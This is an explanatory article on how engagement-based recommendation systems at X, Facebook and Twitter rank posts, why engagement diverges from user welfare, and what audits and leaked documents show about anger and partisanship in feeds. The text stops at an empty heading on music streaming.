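# How recommendation and engagement systems optimise for human behaviour, and how more capable AI could change the results

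## What engagement systems optimise, and why behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want

A recommendation system is a computer program that chooses which few items from a large collection to show each person, and in what order. The items may be posts, songs, videos, pictures, products or advertisements. Most large systems choose by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for long sessions and frequent visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. Engineers also rely on engagement because platforms constantly record what users do but rarely learn whether they were glad of it afterwards.

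Engagement therefore serves as a measurable proxy for user welfare, meaning how good using a system is for a person by that person's own considered judgement. Much depends on how far engagement and welfare diverge, and on what happens when a company pushes hard on engagement in the hope that welfare will follow.

### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, makes a convenient example because it publishes its code. It released the current system on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and the notes to a later release by X (2026) describe each step. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search of the whole network for posts that match the user's past engagement. The software discards duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked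 accounts. A ranking model, the program that scores items for a user and decides their order, then estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, and also muting, blocking or reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

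Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, the system shows the user the highest-scoring posts. It logs what the user does next and uses the log to make later predictions and retrain the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the cycle as behaviour, data, algorithm, exposure, and then behaviour again.

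A post's ranking depends heavily on how much weight each action gets. In August 2026, a like on X counted for 0.5 points, a repost for about 1, a reply for about 5 and a copied link for about 20, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a reader will like one post and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. The post's score from these two actions is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Another post has a 4% chance of each, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. The second post ranks higher, although only a fifth as many readers would like it. Its score is the same whether the replies are grateful or furious.

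X is not unusual in this. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found an engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical ranking system as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. Their paper reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and from universities.

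The workshop found no consensus on how to choose the weights that best keep users coming back over the long run. In practice, companies rely on A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks, with clicks and views among the usual measures. Companies also keep some users on the old version for six to twelve months to measure the combined effect of a batch of changes. So "the platform maximises engagement" can refer to the formula, the launch tests or the company's yearly targets, and these may differ.

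### What a click reveals

Ranking a feed by predicted behaviour relies on an old assumption from economics, that what people choose shows what they want. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could infer consumers' preferences from their purchases, without asking about their inner states. Preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences, while what people say they want or value when asked are called stated preferences. If the two always agreed, a feed ranked by predicted behaviour would also be the feed people would ask for.

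People's behaviour and their stated preferences agree only in part. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, shuffled them together, and asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets in that feed lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Behaviour was therefore a tolerable guide to what these users wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*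 (2025) found a larger gap. Its participants chose values for their feed to promote, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order of their engagement feed. That comparison measures something narrower than welfare, though, since a person may enjoy plenty of posts that express no particular value.

One reason for the gap, according to Lerman, is that quick emotional reactions are frequent and similar across people, while reflective judgement is slow and leaves fewer traces in behaviour. A model trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn the emotional reactions best.

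Behaviour can mislead even when it isn't biased towards impulse. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a benevolent system that receives only a noisy signal of each person's taste and recommends whatever that person most probably prefers. If 10% of people have a minority taste and the noise affects both groups symmetrically, minority content gets at most 10% of recommendations. With pure noise it gets none, because the majority's choice is always the safer guess. Asymmetric noise can instead raise the minority share to as much as 20%. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a similar population and finds that ranking for engagement can leave users much worse off, while showing a mixture of popular and niche items early on lets a platform learn who likes what while losing little engagement.

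These problems would exist even if a platform only observed its users, but acting on the measurements adds another. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, noted that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once it becomes a target. Clicks may track interest quite well until a site ranks by them, at which point items that attract more clicks than their content merits, such as those with misleading headlines, rise to the top. YouTube ranked for clicks until 2012, when it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, another proxy. Cunningham and colleagues recount that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

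### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A host who goes by behaviour alone refills it. The paper deliberately sets greed aside by assuming a platform whose only aim is to make users happy. That platform still goes wrong because it can observe only how much people consume.

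In this model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it arrives. With probability *p*, the content's "moreishness", the item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. For every item, it also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time it expects to lose to impulse. The user's welfare is defined by the reflective self's judgement.

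A visit then falls into two stretches. While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the impulsive self may carry on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and returns nothing. Adding up:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

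If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The problem is in the last terms, where moreishness adds to the items viewed but subtracts from the value. Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish while changing nothing else.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
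| 0 | 10 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | +11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | +1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (a visit would be worth −4, so the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where engagement nearly triples and then falls to zero. This is how the paper explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. The paper proves that, on a path like this, the user's net value is exactly zero when engagement is highest. Sessions would also grow longer if a platform made its content better, raising *v* and *q* with no moreishness at all, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

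Comparing two feeds shows the same thing without probabilities. In both, each item takes up time worth 1 unit to the user. Feed A holds the user for 10 items worth 3 units each, so the user gains 30 units, gives up 10 in time and ends up 20 ahead. Feed B holds the user for 40 items worth 0.9 units on average, perhaps because the first 12 are worth 3 each and the rest are worth nothing. The user gains 36 units, gives up 40 in time and ends up 4 behind. A company that measures items viewed in an A/B test finds that B gets four times the engagement, and launches B.

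One objection to this example is that, in Kleinberg and colleagues' own model, a user who foresaw a loss of 4 would never open Feed B, and the test would reflect that. Feed B therefore wins only while people misjudge what a visit will be like, though they may well do so for longer than the week or two of a launch test. The objection doesn't apply to the table's row at *p* = 0.95. That user still comes out 1 ahead and keeps returning, so this feed would beat Feed A in a test on items viewed, however long the test ran, even though the user has lost 19 of their 20 units.

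Some evidence suggests that the length of a test can change its result. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both results suggest that people's reflective preferences eventually affect their behaviour, at least whether they come back.

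Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, in their model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare some content to salad, which a host can safely refill. If *p* never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value lies within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for the user has visits of 10 items, then choosing by engagement reduces the user's welfare by at most about 2.3 units out of roughly 20.

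Outside those conditions, optimising for engagement can go wrong in two ways. One is the slide into moreishness already described. The other can happen even when users aren't acting on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Raghavan, 2022), a plain-language summary of the work, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve their problem in a few minutes. If they have to spend an hour watching a series of muddled ones instead, engagement goes up.

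Real content probably mixes good and bad. Suppose that more moreish items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, with the other numbers as before. Engagement and welfare then rise together until welfare peaks at about 24.7, when *p* is near 0.68 and the user views 12 items. Engagement keeps rising to about 40 items, by which point welfare is back to zero. Raising engagement beyond the welfare peak is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the real goal starts to fall. This simple model assumes that the user forecasts well and has fixed tastes, so it leaves out induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want that the system itself may cause.

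### When creators adapt to the score

Creators and sellers change their work in response to what a system rewards, so the stock of content is not fixed, as the discussion so far has assumed. This is called producer adaptation, and the publication of X's code gave an unusually open view of it. Hutchinson's account of the weights appeared as advice on what to post. Within two weeks, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians and marketers in *X Opens Algorithm* how native video, chains of replies and penalties for links would affect their promotion.

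Adaptation can be cruder than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding at Facebook that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

Platforms change their ranking systems in response to creators' behaviour, and creators then adapt to the changes. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick for people who post on X, reports that the company introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to such a post will not count towards its ranking, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this exclusion was switched on. The episode still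 illustrates Goodhart's law in a single term of the ranking formula. A reply was worth 5 points because people who reply are usually interested, but replies became a less reliable sign of interest when the points gave creators a reason to fish for them.

Ordinary A/B tests largely miss the effect of ranking on what creators post, because they divide viewers into groups while the same creators supply the posts for every group. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on creators. The comparison by Milli and colleagues has the same limit. If Twitter's users had already learned to write what the ranking favoured, the chronological feed would have contained those tweets too, and the long-term effect of the ranking could be larger than the one measured.

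### The case for behaviour

Platforms should still look at what people do. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the following three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Whether time spent reflects what people want is disputed, but return visits are harder to dismiss, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to visit. Participants in the workshop reported that chronological feeds reduced return visits too. They also found that effortful actions, such as writing a longer comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, were better predictors of whether a user would stay than passive ones. For a good deal of content, such as a recipe somebody saves or a song somebody plays for years, behaviour is probably the best evidence of what people want.

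Surveys also have faults. Platforms ask only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of items, so engineers must train a model to predict the missing answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also seldom give a rating below 4 on five-point scales.

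Even accurate survey answers may not settle what a feed should show. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked their participants' tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. It is debatable whether that serves the reader's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a more modest use of surveys, to check where engagement is a reliable guide to what people want. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the platform should help people stop.

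The concern about more capable AI is that it might widen the existing gap between engagement and user welfare. Better models could predict people's reactions more accurately and generate new material to increase engagement, whereas present systems mostly choose among things people have made. Any such widening would be hard to foresee or control because users, creators and models all keep adjusting to one another.

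## News feeds on Facebook and X

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the scrolling page of posts where users spent most of their time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the new ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, did less for people's well-being than contact with others. He also said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook, so the company appeared to be giving up some engagement for the sake of their well-being.

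Facebook also had a commercial reason for the 2018 change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had all declined during 2017. Original posts, such as people's own photos and writing, had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually leave Facebook altogether. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. With the change, Facebook gave up some viewing time in the hope of getting more of another form of engagement, conversation.

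### How Facebook scored a conversation

Under Facebook's internal point system, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. A post with 10 likes and 5 significant comments therefore scored 160, compared with 100 for a post with 100 likes and no comments. Facebook then adjusted these totals with multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the points to measure its success and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

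Facebook derived these weights partly from experiments on what encourages people to post. According to an internal note described by the broadcaster KEYT, staff arranged for some users' posts to get slightly more likes and others' slightly more comments, then used the results to predict how many more posts those users would write. So a comment earned many points at least partly because comments keep people posting. That was a reasonable way to address the decline in original posts, but a comment's effect on posting is a poor measure of what a post, or the argument underneath it, is worth to readers.

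Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, the year after it introduced "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like. But all five reactions counted equally, so a violent image that made people angry could rise in the feed just as a wedding photo could. Some staff saw the problem early, and one warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", as quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The same employee thought the weighting might also let in more spam and clickbait.

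The new ranking worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Daily use is one of the better behavioural signs that people value a service, but in this case it mostly improved while many users reported worse feeds.

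### What publishers and parties did next

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading best. His example, BuzzFeed's list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to reach an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

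Peretti had a stake in the issue, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and concluded that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism, and that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. In memos, they described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

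Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but ultimately used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

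This is probably the clearest record of producers adapting to a large platform, but most of it consists of what producers said about themselves, and a party that wants to run a negative campaign may be glad to blame an algorithm. The outside figures don't show how much the ranking change contributed either. Hagey and Horwitz cite the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period began before the ranking change and during a national crisis. Nieman Lab also cites a 2017 report that highly partisan publishers were already especially good at provoking their readers' anger. Facebook's change rewarded a skill that some publishers had before 2018, so it is hard to tell how much of the later anger it added.

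### Facebook's repairs and its reply

Several Facebook employees proposed ways to undo the damage. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others focused on "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a term in the ranking that raised a post's position if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

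Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for interactions that were good for people, but two years later a change meant to make the feed better for people could go ahead only if it did not materially lower MSI. The measure therefore limited what the company was willing to repair, in addition to giving outsiders a target to game, which is the usual example of Goodhart's law.

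Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero in 2020, three years after making it worth five likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists later weights in which a like still earns 1 point and the points for reaction emojis start at 0. By then the formula used more than 10,000 variables and the average post scored a few hundred points, so no single weight determined what people saw. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a ranking that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

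Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", writing that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to track and limit this. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a report carried by Canal Meio that Facebook had done significant research and tested various versions of the ranking before launch.

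Stone was right that nobody has shown that political division began with the change. But the internal memos made a narrower claim about which posts the feed favoured and what publishers made as a result. Pusateri's point about testing is also limited, because Facebook could have learned little from an ordinary A/B test before launch about what BuzzFeed or a Polish party would do afterwards.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

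The Facebook evidence came from leaked documents, but on Twitter researchers could measure the feed from outside. The audit by Milli and colleagues compared the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds of 806 users. A browser extension saved the ranked tweets and covered the page while it worked, so that participants didn't see them early. Participants reported which tweets they wanted more of, what emotions each author expressed and what emotions they themselves felt. For political tweets, they also recorded the tweet's leaning, whether it was hostile to the other political side and how it changed their view of each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

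| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
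| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, here among tweets in the chronological feed. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the engagement-ranked feed was angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. The figure would be about 70% for anger in political tweets and about 57% for partisanship and hostility, so the two feeds overlapped a good deal.

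The researchers had expected the engagement-ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Happiness did rise, by 0.12, but anger, sadness and anxiety also rose, contrary to their prediction. The ranking seems to have favoured strong emotion in general, which in political tweets was mostly anger.

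Participants gave lower ratings to the political tweets that the ranking chose, which counts against the explanation that it shows angry politics because people like it. Most earlier studies could not rule out this explanation, because they found only that emotional posts got more engagement, which might reflect whom people had chosen to follow. Comparing the feed with recent tweets from followed accounts deals with part of the problem, but without the ratings it would still be possible that a user who follows a mild-mannered journalist prefers that journalist's angry tweets.

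Readers may misjudge how angry a tweet's author is, particularly when the author is on the other political side. The researchers checked for this by having the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets, and the results were broadly the same. The unrepresentative sample is harder to correct for. Just over half the participants were under 35, compared with a third of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in that survey.

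Other audits also found that the ranking favoured emotion, but their findings on politics are less uniform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes Twitter's own experiment on about two million users, which compared the ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the study found no such effect for extreme groups. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) looked only at accounts people already followed. For the 51 participants on the far left, the ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. These results can all be true, since a feed may favour a user's own side among the accounts they follow while also adding popular posts by strangers.

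### The same tweets ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues asked what participants' feeds would have looked like if Twitter had ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want more like it. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty collected, with ties broken at random.

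The feed ranked by stated preference was less angry than the engagement-ranked feed. It also contained less sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in what people posting expressed and in what readers felt. The fall in hostility was as one-sided as the fall in partisanship, since the hostility that disappeared was mainly towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

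This complicates the idea that engagement reflects people's prejudices while surveys reflect their better judgement. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race without thinking and regret it on reflection, but favour their own party deliberately. If so, ranking by stated preference will reduce racial bias but leave partisan bias in place.

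Sorting twenty tweets into three levels produces many ties, so the tie-breaking rule decides much of the feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell greatly and readers' exposure to their own side did not rise. However, these feeds were all hypothetical, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the tweets available to fill them. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might include civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read. Trials of other rankings on live feeds have since tested some of these possibilities.

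### Values people hold and posts they answer

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with users' general values rather than their ratings of each post. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and achievement. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed this list of values, which has been validated across cultures. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled which of the values each post expressed.

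The researchers collected each person's "Following" feed, which holds posts from the accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. They tested whether a post from a followed account was more likely to reach the "For You" feed if it expressed a given value. Posts expressing conservation, Schwartz's term for tradition, conformity and security, were more likely to reach it (coefficient 0.133), and posts expressing openness to change were slightly more likely to (0.034). Posts about personal success and power (−0.036) and posts about caring for other people or for nature (−0.054) were less likely to.

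To compare these results with people's own values, the researchers ordered the 19 values by their importance to each person and by how strongly the ranking promoted them. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between people's values and the posts of accounts they followed averaged 0.302, so people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them. The correlation between their values and what the ranking promoted averaged −0.150, which means the ranking tended slightly to favour values they cared less about.

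| Rank correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet in the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security may therefore lead the ranking model to show them more posts like it, giving them more to argue with. In terms of the two-selves model, the ranking would be learning from the impulsive self.

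The explanation is plausible, but the study's evidence for it is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the 961 engagements from 149 participants, or only about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The promotion figures also seem to describe what X favoured across all users. If so, they show that the feed's general tilt suited Democrats badly, but not that each Democrat's own replies produced it. A simpler explanation would be that posts expressing values Republicans hold attracted more engagement on X overall, a pattern the researchers found in the public counts of likes, reposts and replies.

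The mismatch seems more robust for Democrats than for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, the correlation for Democrats was −0.199, close to the original result, while for Republicans it was slightly positive at 0.037. Both groups thought the feed matched their values better than the measurements indicated. Their estimates of which values X promoted correlated positively with their own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats.

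Some of the publicity went beyond the paper's findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, and that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. In the study, however, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well and far outnumbered replies. The study also could not test whether the feed drifts further as the algorithm improves, because its data came from one ranking system over a couple of months.

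### Whom people follow

Both audits treat the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice and look for what the ranking adds. But people often find accounts to follow in their ranked feed, so the ranking partly determines whom they follow. A randomised experiment in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

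Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

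The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following these accounts after switching the ranking off, so the accounts' posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. A chronological feed therefore reflects what the ranking once recommended as well as what the user chose. If Twitter's ranking had led people to follow angrier accounts over the years, the comparison by Milli and colleagues would not measure that part of its effect.

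Their comparison also combines two things a ranked feed does: reordering posts from followed accounts and adding posts by strangers. The figures for anger and hostility therefore don't show how much each contributed. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts, but their results leave out whatever the strangers' posts add.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about claiming that feeds cause lasting hostility. Participants in the Milli audit felt worse about the other side immediately after reading individual tweets. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party, over seven weeks on X. The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram found none over up to three months. The feeling may fade. Lasting hostility may also take years to build up, or depend on changes in what everyone posts,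 and an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks would detect neither.

### Reading the ranker X introduced in 2026

The Milli data date from 2023 and the Epstein data from 2024, and X has since replaced the ranking model. The new model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. Twitter's 2023 ranker already predicted how likely each user was to take ten kinds of action, as Milli and colleagues note, so the change is in how the system arrives at its predictions. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), an article on the first code release, a researcher overstates the change by describing the old ranker as a formula that counted a post's likes, shares and replies.

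Engineers used to supply a ranking model with features, which are quantities they chose and defined, such as how often a user has replied to a given author. According to X's published notes, the company has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. The transformer instead takes the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to and shared, along with the candidate posts, and predicts the probability of each action on each candidate. It assesses each candidate separately, so a post's probabilities do not depend on the other candidates. The system then combines the probabilities in a weighted sum, as before.

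The weights therefore remain a list of numbers that a person can read and change, at least inside the company. Twitter had published them in 2023, but in January 2026 X withheld them "for security reasons". It also did not release the trained model or its training data. In May it added a small trained model that anyone could run. It published the weights in August, in a release that made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to let frequent posters download a record of any labels its systems had attached to their accounts or posts.

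*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code written with the help of AI, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. A like has a weight of 0.5, and a report has a weight of −234, which is large because reports are rare. If the model gives a particular reader a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points for that reader, slightly more than the 0.2 it gains from a 40% chance of a like. Some people have misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

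By August the model was making about sixty predictions for each post. X adds these into a score, then adjusts it. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. X then spreads out similar posts. Anyone who wants to know why one post appeared above another has to trace all these steps, and still can't tell from the code how the model arrived at its probabilities.

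Changes in those probabilities can reorder the feed even if every published number stays the same. Suppose an older model predicts a 2% chance that a user will reply to each of two posts, one calm and one provocative. With a reply weight of 5, each post gets 0.10 points from this term. A more accurate model, which reflects the user's habit of arguing, predicts a 0.5% chance of a reply to the calm post and an 8% chance of a reply to the provocative one. The posts now get 0.025 and 0.40 points. To make up the difference, the calm post's chance of being liked would have to be 75 percentage points higher than the provocative post's.

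John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decision-making in such systems is increasingly moving into neural networks that even the company's own engineers do not understand. An engineer who suspected that a hand-made feature was favouring angry posts could remove it and see what happened. The transformer has no single part to remove, though the engineer can still change the training data, the weights or the later adjustments. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the live feed runs on it. Narayanan noted of the 2023 release that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter's own file changed soon after publication.

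X's response to the Epstein study shows that weights are still useful for correcting the feed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke, and that the company had known angry replies led it to show people more of these posts. He said that in July 2026 X gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. His statement appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

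The published code describes a smaller change. When the user and the person who wrote an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making the total four times the usual weight, not fifteen. An ordinary reply is also weighted 10 times as heavily as a like, down from as much as 27 times in 2023. The extra weight relies on a sensible guess that people reply to friends for better reasons than to strangers, and Bier's account supports the idea that replies were driving the problem. But he didn't say how X had measured ragebait, and the model still counts an angry reply to a friend as a reply.

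## Music streaming

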